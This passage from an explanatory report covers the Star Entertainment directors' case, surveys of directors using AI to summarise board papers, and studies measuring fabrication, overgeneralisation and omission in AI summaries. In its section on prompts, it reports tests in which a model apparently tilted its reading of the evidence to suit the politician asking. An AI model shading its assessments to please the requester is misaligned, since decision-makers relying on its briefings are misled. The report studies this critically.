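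The board met on 26 July. The only written information in its papers about Suncity and Salon 95 was a passing reference in Bekier's chief executive's report from May. Lee found that a reasonable person in Bekier's position would have told the directors what was in the email, explained the risks and recommended at least suspending business with Suncity until Star had satisfactory information about its probity. Bekier did none of this. A series of small, mostly sensible cuts removed a repeat fault from the press 4 summary, but here the information stopped with one senior person who had the full warning.

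By August 2019 Bekier also knew about a visa refusal for Suncity's Mr Chau, police exclusions and press allegations about Suncity's dealings with Crown, a rival casino company. When The Age asked why Star still worked with Suncity, he replied, "Why not?" Lee found a separate breach in how Bekier responded to this information before that month's board meeting.

Star also misled its bank. China UnionPay, a payment-card network, prohibited the use of its cards for gambling, but Star let customers gamble with them and disguised the payments as hotel and entertainment expenses. According to ASIC, customers obtained more than A$900 million through terminals belonging to National Australia Bank (NAB) between 2013 and 2019. On 6 November 2019, Star learned that UnionPay was considering action against NAB. According to Lawyers Weekly's *The case against Star's chief legal officer*, Star had replied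 by midday the next day that people spent the money only on accommodation and entertainment. Martin had approved the email, which Lee called "badly misleading".

In March 2020 Bekier read a warning letter containing the statement that the transactions had no gambling component. He accepted at trial that he knew this was false, yet he never asked to see everything Star had told NAB. NAB had asked the right question, but Star was the only party it could ask.

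Martin argued that it was not her role to report such matters to the board, and that Bekier already knew. Lee rejected both points. *Section 180 in action*, by the law firm Mallesons, explains that she had a direct line to the chairman and did not fulfil her duty by telling only the chief executive. A rule that everything goes through the chief executive does not protect the board if he is the one withholding the warning.

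The non-executive directors won largely because they were entitled to expect the chief executive and general counsel to tell them about serious risks, and neither did. Some of the information was in their board packs, but Clayton Utz notes in *What directors and officers need to know about ASIC's Court result* that it was sometimes in appendices or understated in the chief executive's reports. ASIC also claimed both that management had kept the risks from the board and that the board should have known about them anyway. Hall & Wilcox, in *Star decision sends powerful warning to management and boards across Australia*, thinks that arguing both weakened ASIC's case.

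Centro's directors lost because facts they already had contradicted the accounts, while Star's directors won because the facts they had were too few, or too mildly worded, to make reliance on management unreasonable. Taken alone, this rule gives directors a better defence the more thoroughly management filters what they read. Australian law limits this effect because it also takes into account what directors would have known with ordinary care, and Hall & Wilcox expects new anti-money-laundering rules to leave boards more exposed.

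Lee cautioned that clearing the directors was not an endorsement of how the board had worked. The minutes recorded little sustained questioning of management, apart from one occasion when a director named Sheppard pressed for details of a credit evaluation. *Australia* (2026), Practice Source's repost of an ABC News report, adds Lee's observation that it took investigative journalism and a statutory inquiry to expose Star's problems.

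In June 2026, Lee ordered Bekier to pay A$700,000 and disqualified him from managing companies for six years (Halstead, Brolsma and colleagues, 2026, *ASIC v Bekier*). Martin received a A$400,000 penalty and a seven-year disqualification. Both are appealing against the findings of liability, while ASIC has accepted the result for the non-executive directors.

### Swollen board packs and AI summaries

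Star's directors had also argued that nobody could expect them to read their board papers in full, because the papers were so long and often arrived late. Lee rejected this argument in the liability judgment, holding that directors "cannot rely upon an inability to cope with the volume of information they receive". If a pack is too long or arrives too late, the board should make management change it, as Middleton told the Centro directors fifteen years earlier.

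He was nevertheless blunt about how bad board packs have become. AICD's *AI and board reporting*, from the Australian directors' institute, quotes his remark that a modest bundle of papers now resembles "an electronic publishing project". Executive summaries sit on top of summaries of summaries, followed by annexures and technical appendices. Directors read what looks central, skim the rest and assume, wrongly in Star's case, that somebody would have highlighted anything alarming.

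Mondaq's *Star decision key learnings for the employment and safety context* mentions board packs of 300 to 700 pages. At two minutes a page, 500 pages would take almost 17 hours to read. Lee accepted that no rational person could meaningfully evaluate every page in the time available. The Governance Institute of Australia's *What the Star litigation means for directors* suggests that packs grow partly because including everything protects the author. If something goes wrong, the author can show that the information was in the pack. A long pack can therefore leave directors less informed while making it easier to argue that management told them.

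AI summaries are an obvious remedy for long board papers, and Lee thought it would be "jejune" to deny that many directors already use them informally. He didn't find this inherently objectionable, but he was concerned about a "quiet normalisation of private reliance by them upon computer-generated distillations" without a policy agreed by the board. Directors might then stop demanding shorter papers because software could summarise the long ones. He thought AI could help directors understand the papers, but that their duty remains personal and requires human judgement.

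In the same passage, which the blog Shadow AI Watch (2026) quotes at length, Lee also wanted boards to know how information "is being reduced and relied upon", both when management prepares the papers and when directors digest them. These remarks do not bind later courts, because nobody's liability in the case depended on AI. The law firm Maddocks reads them as encouraging about AI in general, which seems fair as long as directors also read their papers.

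The case also shows why it matters who writes the minutes. None of the non-executive directors gave evidence in person, so Lee relied heavily on signed minutes to establish what they had known. Bell notes that companies now use AI to transcribe board meetings and draft minutes, and lists fabrication and bias among the risks. A court trying to establish what an AI-written report told a board might then have to start from AI-written minutes. The directors could correct the draft before signing, but only if they remembered the meeting well enough to notice the errors.

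### A filter on top of a filter

These cases are good evidence of how warnings get lost, but not of how often, because investigators looked into them only after deaths, a financial crisis or a scandal. Nobody has gone through the board packs of companies where nothing went wrong and counted the warnings that managers left out.

The decisive line in a report is also easier to find in hindsight. Photographs showed foam coming off on more than 80% of the 79 shuttle missions with usable images, and nearly all of those shuttles came home. A manager who treated every report of lost foam as an emergency would have raised many false alarms. Lee similarly thought that hindsight bias may have affected parts of ASIC's case.

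The cases do help show how an AI summary could add a second filter to management's. Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *Information oversight and modern duty of care* points out that management has already selected and condensed the information that reaches a board. If Star's directors had given their July 2018 papers to an AI tool, its summary could not have included the contents of the email or the parts of KPMG's findings that management had kept back. The tool would have had the reference in the chief executive's report, with the chief executive's emphasis, and might well have left it out as minor.

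Directors have a duty to enquire only when something arouses their suspicion, or would have aroused a prudent director's. A summary could also keep that duty from arising, because a director who reads two pages instead of 500 is less likely to come across anything suspicious. Lee's insistence that directors read the papers closes this gap in law, but in practice a busy director may read only the summary.

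As with the factory logs, AI could help more by searching the papers than by summarising them. A director could ask for every mention of Suncity in the past year's board packs, with page numbers, and find the appendices that a tired reader would skip. A NASA manager could have asked how the foam in the tests compared with the foam that hit the wing, and the answer was on the slide. At the ice-cream maker Blue Bell, a search of the board papers for listeria test results would probably have found nothing, which should have worried the directors. They would have needed access to the laboratory reports, which management held, to see the results.

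## Surveys of how many decision-makers use AI summaries

In the Star case, Justice Lee assumed that many directors already use AI informally on their board papers. Several organisations have tried to measure how many do, and their 2026 figures range from 40% to 92% of directors. Most of that gap probably comes from whom they asked and how, rather than real differences between boards.

### Directors who answered for themselves

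The highest figure comes from OnBoard, which sells software for running board meetings. Its *2026 Board Effectiveness Survey* (2026), which closed on 1 June, covered 531 "governance professionals", including directors, chief executives, company secretaries and administrators. Of the directors, 92% had used AI for board work in the previous six months, and 54% of those users had used it for "summarizing board books [board packs], reports, or documents". That is about half of all the directors surveyed.

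OnBoard does not give the number of directors among the 531, and some of them have little in common with the directors of Star or Boeing. Almost as many of the AI users, 53%, had used it to write or tidy up minutes, which is normally a company secretary's job. OnBoard says this is because one person on a small non-profit board may be director, administrator and executive at once. Among directors of commercial organisations, the figure for summarising was 62%.

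OnBoard ends the report with a pitch for its own AI product. It says there is an over 90% chance that several members of the reader's board ran their board book through a consumer AI tool in the last ninety days. The survey data don't support that figure, because OnBoard asked about a six-month period, and a director who ticked the summarising option might have summarised an industry report instead of a board book.

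*Corporate Board Member*, a magazine for directors, surveyed 104 directors of US public companies in mid-2026 with the Diligent Institute, the research arm of a board-software company. According to *As Board AI Use Rises, Rules And Oversight Remain Scarce*, 82% had used generative AI in their board work in the previous six months. Roughly 30% had used it to summarise board books or meeting materials, and about 45% to prepare for discussions.

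The 82% was up from 66% the previous September. That earlier poll, which Corporate Board Member's *A Pulse Check On AI In The Boardroom* calls "focus-group style", counted everyone from dabblers to regular users. It put "intelligence summarization" at 39%. That phrase could cover news and market reports, so the later 30% for board materials doesn't mean that summarising has declined.

In PwC's 2026 survey of directors, a much lower share, 40%, said they used AI in their "oversight role", up from 35% a year earlier. A director who asks ChatGPT to explain an acronym before a meeting has used AI for board work but might not describe that as oversight.

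The Norwegian School of Economics has published the most about its survey method. In *AI in the Norwegian Boardroom*, Lang, Lien and Timmermans (2026) analysed 777 usable responses that they gathered from board members between 22 January and 28 February. They worked with Orgbrain, whose board platform includes AI that drafts minutes. *AI is in Norwegian boardrooms* (Kragh, 2026) names the accounting firm KPMG as another partner.

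Of the 717 people who answered the question about their use of AI in board work, 19.5% chose "often", 37.7% "occasionally" and 15.5% "experimenting". The report's headline figure of three in four combines all three groups. Without the experimenters, it would be 57%. Among the 513 people who listed what they used AI for, 40% used it to pre-read or summarise board materials, which is roughly 29% of the 717.

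Lang and colleagues invited people through Orgbrain's customer list, directors' associations and LinkedIn. They estimate that the invitation reached 70,000 people, so about 1% returned a usable response. More than half of the respondents used AI every day. The researchers therefore treat their adoption figures as an upper bound for Norwegian board members. The true share may have risen since the survey, because three-quarters of respondents expected to use AI more over the following year.

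### What company secretaries know

Deloitte and the Society for Corporate Governance surveyed 92 public and 14 private companies in March and April for Deloitte's *Board use of AI* (2026). Most of the respondents were company secretaries, in-house lawyers and other governance staff. The question was whether, "to your knowledge", the board or its committee members had used AI in a list of meeting-related activities in the past six months. Of the 73 public companies that answered, 71% were unsure. No more than 21% chose any other answer, including summarising pre-read materials.

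Deloitte describes board adoption as early-stage and inconsistent. But seven in ten respondents didn't know whether their directors use AI, and at mid-sized public companies 85% were unsure, so the survey is poor evidence of how many directors do. The answers do suggest that the people who assemble board packs don't know what directors do with them.

Directors have reasons not to disclose that they use AI. Nearly half of the public companies in Deloitte's survey did not expressly support its use in board work. Admitting to it can also be embarrassing. In *Using AI on board papers* (Bolton, 2026), Nicholas Davis, a professor at the University of Technology Sydney, says that when he discusses the subject with leaders, someone always claims that they would never use AI to summarise a paper, and those who have admitted it become defensive. Boards also face pressure to adopt AI, so some directors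 may exaggerate their use. About one in six of OnBoard's respondents named slow or ineffective adoption of AI as something their board should improve.

In the *Corporate Board Member* survey, 49% of directors had heard of board members using consumer AI tools for board work, yet 96% knew of no case in which anyone had entered board materials into a tool outside the approved environment. These results are hard to reconcile, but both could be true if directors use ChatGPT for background research and keep board papers inside approved software. Directors may also be more willing to report a colleague's use of ChatGPT than a leak of confidential papers. Morrison (2026), in *AI*, a post about the same survey, gives figures of 37% for AI tools that the company provides and 24% for AI built into the board portal.

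Craig Emery, company secretary of the phone company Telstra, says its directors did not use AI in their Telstra work until the company built them a dedicated tool. Most of Deloitte's respondents would not have felt able to say the same about their own boards.

The Australian Institute of Company Directors (AICD) found that use was "still relatively limited" but gave no percentage. Its *AI use by directors and boards* relies on interviews with chairs, non-executive directors and experts. AICD's *Insights snapshot* (January 2026) repeats the conclusion and attributes much of the adoption to informal experiments by individuals. AICD surveyed 828 directors in February and March, but the AI questions in its *Director Sentiment Index Survey* (2026) concern the directors' organisations, not their own reading.

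AICD also describes a "two-speed dynamic", in which individual directors use AI privately while their boards have agreed nothing about its use. This largely reconciles "limited" with 92%. A board of eight might have no AI policy, no approved tool and no discussion of AI in its minutes, while six of its members ask Copilot about the board papers at home.

### Comparing the figures

| Source | Who answered | What counted as use | Any use | Summarising, as a share of everyone |
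|---|---|---|---|---|
| OnBoard | Directors among 531 board professionals, to June 2026 | AI for board work, past six months | 92% | About 50%, including documents other than board packs |
| Corporate Board Member | 104 US public-company directors, mid-2026 | Generative AI in board work, past six months | 82% | About 30% |
| Lang and colleagues | 777 Norwegian board members, January–February 2026 | AI in board work, including experiments | 73% | About 29% |
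| PwC | Directors, 2026 | AI "in their oversight role" | 40% | – |
| Deloitte | Mostly company secretaries and lawyers, March–April 2026 | Use "to your knowledge", past six months | 71% unsure | 21% at most |

The figures reported by directors themselves vary less for summarising than for general use. OnBoard's figure is the highest, and its wording is the broadest. About three in ten directors in these samples, and perhaps more, had probably summarised board papers with AI at least once by mid-2026. The share among all directors could be lower, because none of the samples is random and people interested in AI are more likely to fill in a survey about it.

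Some widely reported percentages don't measure use. *AI in the Boardroom* (Chandler, 2026) cites a survey of just over 400 directors, chief executives and finance chiefs by Board Intelligence, which sells board software. In that survey, 98% of respondents' companies had discussed whether to involve AI in board decisions, and 49% had reached the "implementation stage", meaning that they were discussing which parts of the process to hand over. In The Irish Times' *Confusion in business about looming State rules on AI* (2026), half of the 378 Irish directors and business leaders called themselves "intermediate" users of digital and AI tools. That describes their skill, which they could have acquired without using AI to read board papers.

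### GenAI.mil

In December 2025 the US Department of Defense opened GenAI.mil, a platform that now offers Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok to service members, civilian staff and contractors. James Mazol, a senior official, said on 22 September 2026 that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used it (Harper 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). About half a million of them seemed to be using generative AI nearly every day.

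Other counts conflict with Mazol's. Two days later, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported more users in one week than Mazol's total for everyone who had ever used the platform. Either the officials were counting different things or one of them had old data. Constantin (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*, gave 1.5 million "daily users" in June, three times Mazol's estimate of near-daily users in September. The 1.5 million was more likely the number of people who had tried the platform at least once.

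Even a reliable count of users would show little about decision-makers, because it would include both a clerk who uses GenAI.mil to format a travel claim and a general who uses it to condense an intelligence report. Such counts also miss people who read AI-written text without using AI themselves. For example, a member of Congress who has never used a chatbot could be overseeing the Pentagon through a report written with the help of GenAI.mil, a practice described in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026).

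Directors, too, can read AI-written summaries without using AI themselves. AICD found that management uses AI to pick out trends for board packs and that company secretaries use it to edit the papers. Comments from some of Deloitte's respondents also suggest that the AI use they reported was by staff preparing the materials rather than by directors. A director could therefore truthfully tell OnBoard that they had not used AI in the past six months, even if every board pack they read contained AI-written summaries.

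### Whether directors still read the papers

None of these surveys shows how many directors open the original papers after reading an AI summary. AICD lists relying on a summary without reading the papers as a red flag, but has not counted how often it happens. In Corporate Board Member, Keith Enright, a lawyer at Gibson Dunn, imagined a typical case in which a director puts a 700-page pack into ChatGPT and asks for five pages to read on the plane.

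A director might instead read the summary first to decide which papers need the most time, or last to check for anything they missed. Both would have given the same survey answer as the director on the plane. If 30% of directors summarise their packs, the share who depend on the summaries could be anywhere from zero to 30%. Some of the other 70% may not read the papers either.

Deloitte came closest to asking whether directors check AI outputs, with a question about company rules. Only 8% of the 72 public companies that answered it, about six companies, expected directors to review AI outputs, validate sources or check accuracy. Rules on confidentiality were more than three times as common. Having an AI policy may encourage directors to use AI for summaries. In OnBoard's survey, 50% of directors on boards with no AI policy used AI to summarise board books, compared with 80% on boards that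 enforced one. But only 32 respondents, directors or otherwise, came from boards that enforced a policy, and OnBoard notes that these boards tended to be larger and more corporate.

The Norwegian answers about benefits are hard to interpret for the same reason. Among AI users, 79% said it saved time in preparation, 56% felt better informed about complex issues, and 30% said it helped them ask questions in meetings. They could have saved time by drafting emails faster or by reading fewer pages. Feeling better informed is also weak evidence, because a director whose summary left out the repeat fault on press 4 would still feel well informed about that press.

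Surveys can't show how often the summaries are wrong, since respondents can only report the errors they caught. In OnBoard's survey, 14% said that inconsistent or unreliable AI outputs had harmed their board's effectiveness. The low figure could mean that the tools work well or that few people compare the summaries with the board papers. Lang and colleagues found wider concern among Norwegian board members, 69% of whom were concerned about accuracy, though only 22% were concerned about becoming dependent on AI.

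Of the Norwegians, 13% were comfortable with AI as a decision-maker, compared with 53% for AI as decision support. The researchers conclude that board members are unwilling to delegate judgement to AI. But many of the same people already delegate some judgement to AI by letting it choose which five pages of a 700-page pack a director will see.

A better survey would ask which papers a director summarised for one particular meeting, which of those they then opened, and whether they found anything the summary had missed. Board-software companies may be able to do even better, because a portal can log which documents a director opens and for how long. These logs can't prove that a director read a paper, but a director who spent four minutes in a 500-page pack and didn't print it can't have read it.

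## Measured fabrication and distortion in AI summaries

Directors who read only AI summaries can't tell how often they are wrong, but researchers can count the errors by comparing summaries with their sources. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summarising, gives published hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. Some of that range reflects real differences between models and documents. But researchers also define errors differently, and the rate per sentence is lower than the rate per document for the same summaries.

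### How researchers count errors

The most careful way to find errors in a summary is to have people check it against its source sentence by sentence, but this is slow and expensive, and people miss things. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites a software vendor's study of 385 medical consultations in which an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the AI-written notes, while clinicians working unaided found them in 6.2%. Either the clinicians missed many errors or the software was too strict, and the two figures alone don't show which.

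Anyone checking sentences also needs a rule for doubtful cases. *Averaging Bias* (2026) instructed an AI evaluator to mark a sentence unfaithful when in doubt, while Fox and colleagues told their AI reviewers to throw out any alleged error they could defensibly dispute. A summary that changes "think it's the relay" to "probably the relay" could fail under the first rule and pass under the second.

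A summary should be compared with its source document, even if the document is wrong. The judge in *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), a study of models that silently override what a document says, makes this comparison. A summary that silently corrected a technician's mistaken diagnosis would be more accurate about the press, but the directors would never learn of the mistake.

A grader can also pass or fail a whole answer. This is closer to what a reader cares about, since one invented fact can spoil a briefing. But an answer with one bad sentence then counts the same as an answer with ten, and long answers have more chances to fail. Scoring answers on a scale avoids this, though the scores can be inconsistent. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which raters scored 220 emergency-department notes twice on a standard quality scale. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.07, where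 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none.

The cheapest way to measure fabrication in summaries is to use an automatic checker. Vectara, which sells AI software to businesses, runs a public hallucination leaderboard with a checking model called HHEM. HHEM scores each summary from 0 to 1, and Vectara counts anything below 0.5 as a hallucination. HHEM can grade thousands of summaries to the same standard, but its mistakes end up in the results.

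Those mistakes matter most when the true error rate is low. Suppose a checker wrongly flags 3% of sound summaries and misses 30% of bad ones, and a model gets 2% of its summaries wrong. The checker will report

0.02 × 0.7 + 0.98 × 0.03 ≈ 4.3%,

which is more than double the true rate, and about two-thirds of the summaries it flags will be fine. (These numbers are invented.) The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports that specialised detectors such as HHEM struggle on a set of difficult summaries that people had annotated by hand. Vectara's researchers propose a remedy in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025). Their FaithJudge system shows a large language model some errors that people have marked in other summaries of the same article, then asks it to judge a new one.

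AI checkers can do well when they have the full record. Fox and colleagues cite a test in which an AI checker with access to the patient's record agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of statements in summaries of hospital stays. The test did not cover information the summaries left out.

### One sentence in 68, or one note in three

The 1.47% at the bottom of the medical range comes from Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They had GPT-4 write clinical notes from transcripts of mock consultations between doctors and actors. They tried 18 combinations of prompt and workflow on 25 transcripts each, producing 450 notes with 12,999 sentences. Two doctors checked each sentence, and a senior clinician settled disagreements.

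The doctors found 191 sentences that the transcripts did not support, or about one in 68. They classed 82 of these, or 0.6% of all sentences, as fabricated. Another 56 were negations, which contradicted something said in the consultation, and the rest got the context or a cause wrong. The doctors rated 84 of the 191 errors as major, meaning that they could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them.

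Nobody reads one sentence of a clinical note, so the rate per note matters more. If each sentence had an independent 1.47% chance of being wrong, the probability of at least one error in a 40-sentence note would be

1 − (1 − 0.0147)<sup>40</sup> ≈ 0.45.

About 23% of notes would contain a major error. The notes in the study were shorter, averaging 29 sentences, which lowers the 45% estimate for all errors to 35%. Errors probably cluster in the more confusing consultations, so the true share of notes with an error is likely to be lower still. It can't be above 42%, because the 191 sentences with errors can affect at most 191 of the 450 notes.

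The 1.47% is also an average over good and bad designs. In one experiment, the model produced 54 hallucinations in 25 notes, more than a quarter of the study's total, when it first extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from that list. A structured prompt without that step produced nine. A later version of the prompt, with more detailed style rules and an instruction to write "unknown" where information was missing, cut major hallucinations from four to one. A company's own prompt may therefore matter as much as its choice of model, and intuition is a poor guide to which prompt will work, since extracting the facts first sounds like a sensible precaution.

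Fox and colleagues tested newer systems, running 142 consultations through three commercial AI scribes in June and August 2026. These products turn a consultation into a draft note for the doctor to sign. An AI model searched the 565 notes for errors and proposed 5,898 that seemed important. Two models from different developers then tried to refute each one, with a third to break ties, and 618 survived. At least one of these 618 errors appeared in 31.3% of the notes. A physician on the team reviewed 21 of them and upheld 20, and an outside clinician upheld all 12 in a separate sample.

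Two of the three products wrote up physical examinations that could not have happened, because the consultations were by telephone. During one call, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't, and the note still had an examination section describing the rash. Other failures were omissions, and some were invented names and dates that a product connected to the patient's record might have got right. Without the invented names and dates, the rate falls to 24.8%.

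Most of the roughly twentyfold gap between 31.3% and 1.47% comes from the units. Asgari and colleagues' 1.47% becomes roughly 35% when converted to a rate per note of average length. The two teams counted different kinds of error, so the close match is partly luck. Still, a vendor could advertise a product as "98.5% accurate" while a critic warned that a third of the same product's notes contain an error.

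The standard of review makes at least as much difference. Fox and colleagues re-reviewed the alleged errors in a fifth of their notes, using the same model and evidence but an instruction that made it easier to uphold an allegation. The share of allegations upheld rose from 9.3% to 79.0%, and the share of these notes with a verified failure rose from 28% to 97%. An error rate in a sales presentation therefore means very little unless the vendor also explains how the errors were counted.

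### Overgeneralised science

A summary can make a finding sound broader than it was even if it contains no fabricated facts. Peters and Chin-Yee measured this distortion in 4,900 summaries by ten models (*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, 2025). The models summarised 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals, and some also summarised 100 full medical articles.

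Peters and Chin-Yee looked for three features in each text's conclusions:

- Generic claims, which describe a whole category without saying how many ("parental warmth is protective").
- Present-tense claims, which extend a result beyond the people in the study ("the treatment is effective" instead of "was effective").
- Recommendations, which turn a finding into advice.

They classed a conclusion with any of these as "generalised" and one with none as "restricted". They counted an overgeneralisation when the original was restricted and the summary was generalised. In one case, a trial had found that set weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them. It omitted the dose and the 26-week period, and added a claim of safety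 that was not in the trial's conclusion.

Overall, the odds of a generalised conclusion were about twice as high in the AI summaries as in the original abstracts, but the models varied widely. The table gives the results for 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which had generalised conclusions, so a model that never changed the scope of a claim would score 20.

| Model | Generalised summaries, plain request | Generalised summaries, request to avoid inaccuracies |
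|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| Llama 2 70B | 51 | – |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

The strangest result, in the right-hand column, is that asking a model not to introduce inaccuracies made things worse for every model tested that way except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Across the study, it nearly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that mentioning inaccuracy could make it more likely, just as telling someone not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one, but they didn't test this. Asking the model to work step by step made no significant difference overall. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is, from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds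 of a generalised conclusion by 76%, but most people who use a chatbot through its website can't change that setting.

For 100 medical articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also had expert summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts did not overgeneralise significantly compared with the articles. For GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek together, the odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times the experts' odds. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* reports this as "nearly five times as likely", a common misreading of an odds ratio. For example, if 40% of the experts' summaries had contained generalised conclusions, odds 4.85 times as high would mean that 76% of the AI summaries did, a little under double the experts' share.

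The same press release says that models produce "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases. That figure is for Llama 3.3, the worst model, with the prompt that backfired. It also measures the increase in generalised conclusions over the original texts, and some of those conclusions may well be true. Peters and Chin-Yee checked only whether a summary went further than its source, not whether the evidence justified the broader claim. A change of tense was enough to count, though many people would write "the drug reduces blood pressure" in a summary without meaning to exaggerate.

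Their measure is still useful for decision-makers, because the details that summaries omit often determine whether a result applies. A health minister deciding whether to fund dulaglutide for adults would want to know that the patients were young and that the trial lasted 26 weeks.

### News questions

The most widely quoted figure on AI errors, 45%, comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study that the European Broadcasting Union ran with the BBC. The study tested question answering rather than summarising. In May and June 2025, journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, such as "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" and "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?" The assistants had to find their own sources, though the prompts asked them to use the broadcaster's material where possible.

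The journalists graded 2,709 whole answers and found at least one significant issue in 45% of them. Sourcing was the most common problem. In 31% of answers, the assistant gave no source or cited one that did not support the claim. Significant accuracy problems, which are closer to fabrication and distortion, affected 20% of answers, and 14% lacked important context. Gemini raised the overall figure because 76% of its answers had significant issues, mostly with sourcing, compared with 30% to 37% for the other three assistants.

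When a French journalist asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini treated a satirical radio segment as reporting, altered a quotation from it, and linked to an unrelated video from a British newspaper. An assistant summarising a document supplied by the user couldn't choose the wrong source in this way, so the 45% figure is a poor estimate of how often an AI summary of a board paper goes wrong. It is more relevant to an official who asks a chatbot for a briefing without giving it any documents, especially on a fast-moving subject. Nearly half of the answers to questions about Donald Trump's trade war and the Myanmar earthquake had significant problems other than sourcing, compared with 9% for a question about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

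### Prompts that change the conclusion

An official's prompt can also distort a briefing. In tests published in April 2026, AlgorithmWatch gave language models requests like those a policy analyst might write, and varied details such as which politician or institution the requests named.

One prompt asked a model to draft replies to two emails about AI regulation, each with an assessment of which position the evidence supported better. The first email came from the office of Saskia Esken, of Germany's centre-left SPD, and the second from the office of Friedrich Merz, of the centre-right CDU. Both asked for an evidence-based answer that acknowledged uncertainty. The draft for Esken favoured strong regulation and the draft for Merz favoured caution about regulation, both with medium confidence.

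AlgorithmWatch attributes the reversal to the change of politician, but the emails also expressed different views. Esken's office wrote that it supported strong regulation, and Merz's wrote that it worried about the burden on companies. The prompt also told the model to be as helpful as possible to each recipient. The example gives good reason to think that a model may adjust its reading of the evidence to please the person asking, but it doesn't establish that changing the name alone would have caused the reversal.

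Another test changed only the source of an argument for nuclear power. The model rated the argument's strength at 0.78 out of 1 when the prompt attributed it to an economics institute at ETH Zurich, a Swiss university. The rating fell to 0.58 when the prompt attributed the same words to the Swiss Energy Foundation, which campaigns against nuclear power, because the model treated such an argument from the foundation as implausible. Many people would instead take an argument more seriously if it had persuaded an opponent.

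AlgorithmWatch did not measure how often this happens, and some similar changes had no effect. But a fact-checker could confirm every factual statement in both drafts on AI regulation and still miss the problem. The easiest way to detect it is to run the request again with a different name or the opposite stated preference, which takes a minute. A minister who receives only the finished briefing can't do this without the prompt.

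### Whether error rates have fallen

Hallucination rates appear to have fallen furthest on short and simple texts. Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* (2023) reported hallucinations in 3.0% of GPT-4's summaries and 5.1% of Llama 2 70B's, with summaries of about 80 words. By late 2025 the leading models' scores were too close for the test to distinguish between them, so Vectara replaced it.

The new test has more than 7,700 articles instead of 1,000, some of them up to 32,000 tokens long (very roughly 24,000 words), on subjects including law, medicine and finance. About half are complex, such as a technical manual for a computer chip. At launch, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%. Larger models known for their reasoning did worse. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were above 10%, and Gemini 3 Pro, which had just come out, was 13.6%. The articles were much harder than those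 in the old test, so these figures don't mean that models had deteriorated since 2023.

In the new test, rates were higher for complex articles and tended to rise with length. The rise with length may be partly because Vectara let a summary run to 20% of the article's length. As with clinical notes, a longer article could therefore have a summary with more sentences to get wrong. Board packs are both long and complex, so the old 3% rate is a bad guide to them.

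Some of the same models fail more often on Google's factual-accuracy benchmark. On the part that tests whether answers stick to a supplied document, Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.0%, GPT-5 69.6% and Claude Opus 4.5 62.1%, according to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*. Gemini 3 Pro therefore failed on 31% of these tasks, compared with 13.6% of Vectara's, and neither figure is more correct than the other.

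News questions allow a fairer comparison, because the BBC graded answers about its own journalism in two rounds. The share with a significant issue fell from 51% in the first round, published in February 2025, to 37% in the second, a few months later. Refusals also fell, from 3% of questions in the first round to 0.5% in the larger international study, so assistants now answer at least some questions they would once have refused, though not necessarily well.

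Overgeneralisation had not fallen by March 2025, when Peters and Chin-Yee tested the newer models in their study. They conclude that newer models tended to overgeneralise more, but the trend is uneven. Among OpenAI's models, the number of generalised summaries of medical abstracts rose from 34 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 50 for GPT-4 Turbo and 65 for ChatGPT-4o, then fell to 41 for ChatGPT-4.5. Developers have since replaced all of these models, and the results are weak evidence of how their successors would perform.

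Improvement is hardest to judge in clinical notes. Asgari and colleagues used 25 consultations from a public set of 57, and Fox and colleagues included all 57 in their sample, so the two studies come close to a before-and-after comparison of GPT-4 with the products on sale in 2026. On those 57 consultations, 43.4% of the 2026 notes had at least one verified failure. This is no better than the older study's upper limit of 42%, but the 2026 figure includes omissions and was counted differently, so the models could have improved a great deal without these studies showing it.

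A company can measure the error rate of its own board summaries by choosing past summaries at random and paying someone who knows the business to check every sentence against the original papers. If the checker found no errors in 100 summaries, the true rate could still be as high as 3% (at that rate, 100 summaries in a row would be free of errors about one time in twenty). Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 summaries without an error, and the company would need to start again whenever it changed the model or the prompt.

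## Measured omissions and their effect on decisions

Checking every sentence of a summary against the original papers will catch a fabrication but not an omission, such as a missing warning. The doctors in Asgari and colleagues' study checked GPT-4's clinical notes for both, and put the omission rate at 3.45% and the hallucination rate at 1.47%. Other researchers have tried to find out which facts go missing and whether their absence would change a reader's decision.

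### A faithful summary that supports the wrong decision

Suppose the company with forty factories tries out a new light curtain at one of them, and the operations director has to decide whether to order it for all forty. The plant's report has ten lines:

1. We ran the new curtain on twelve presses for 13 weeks.
2. False stops fell from about 50 a month to 15.
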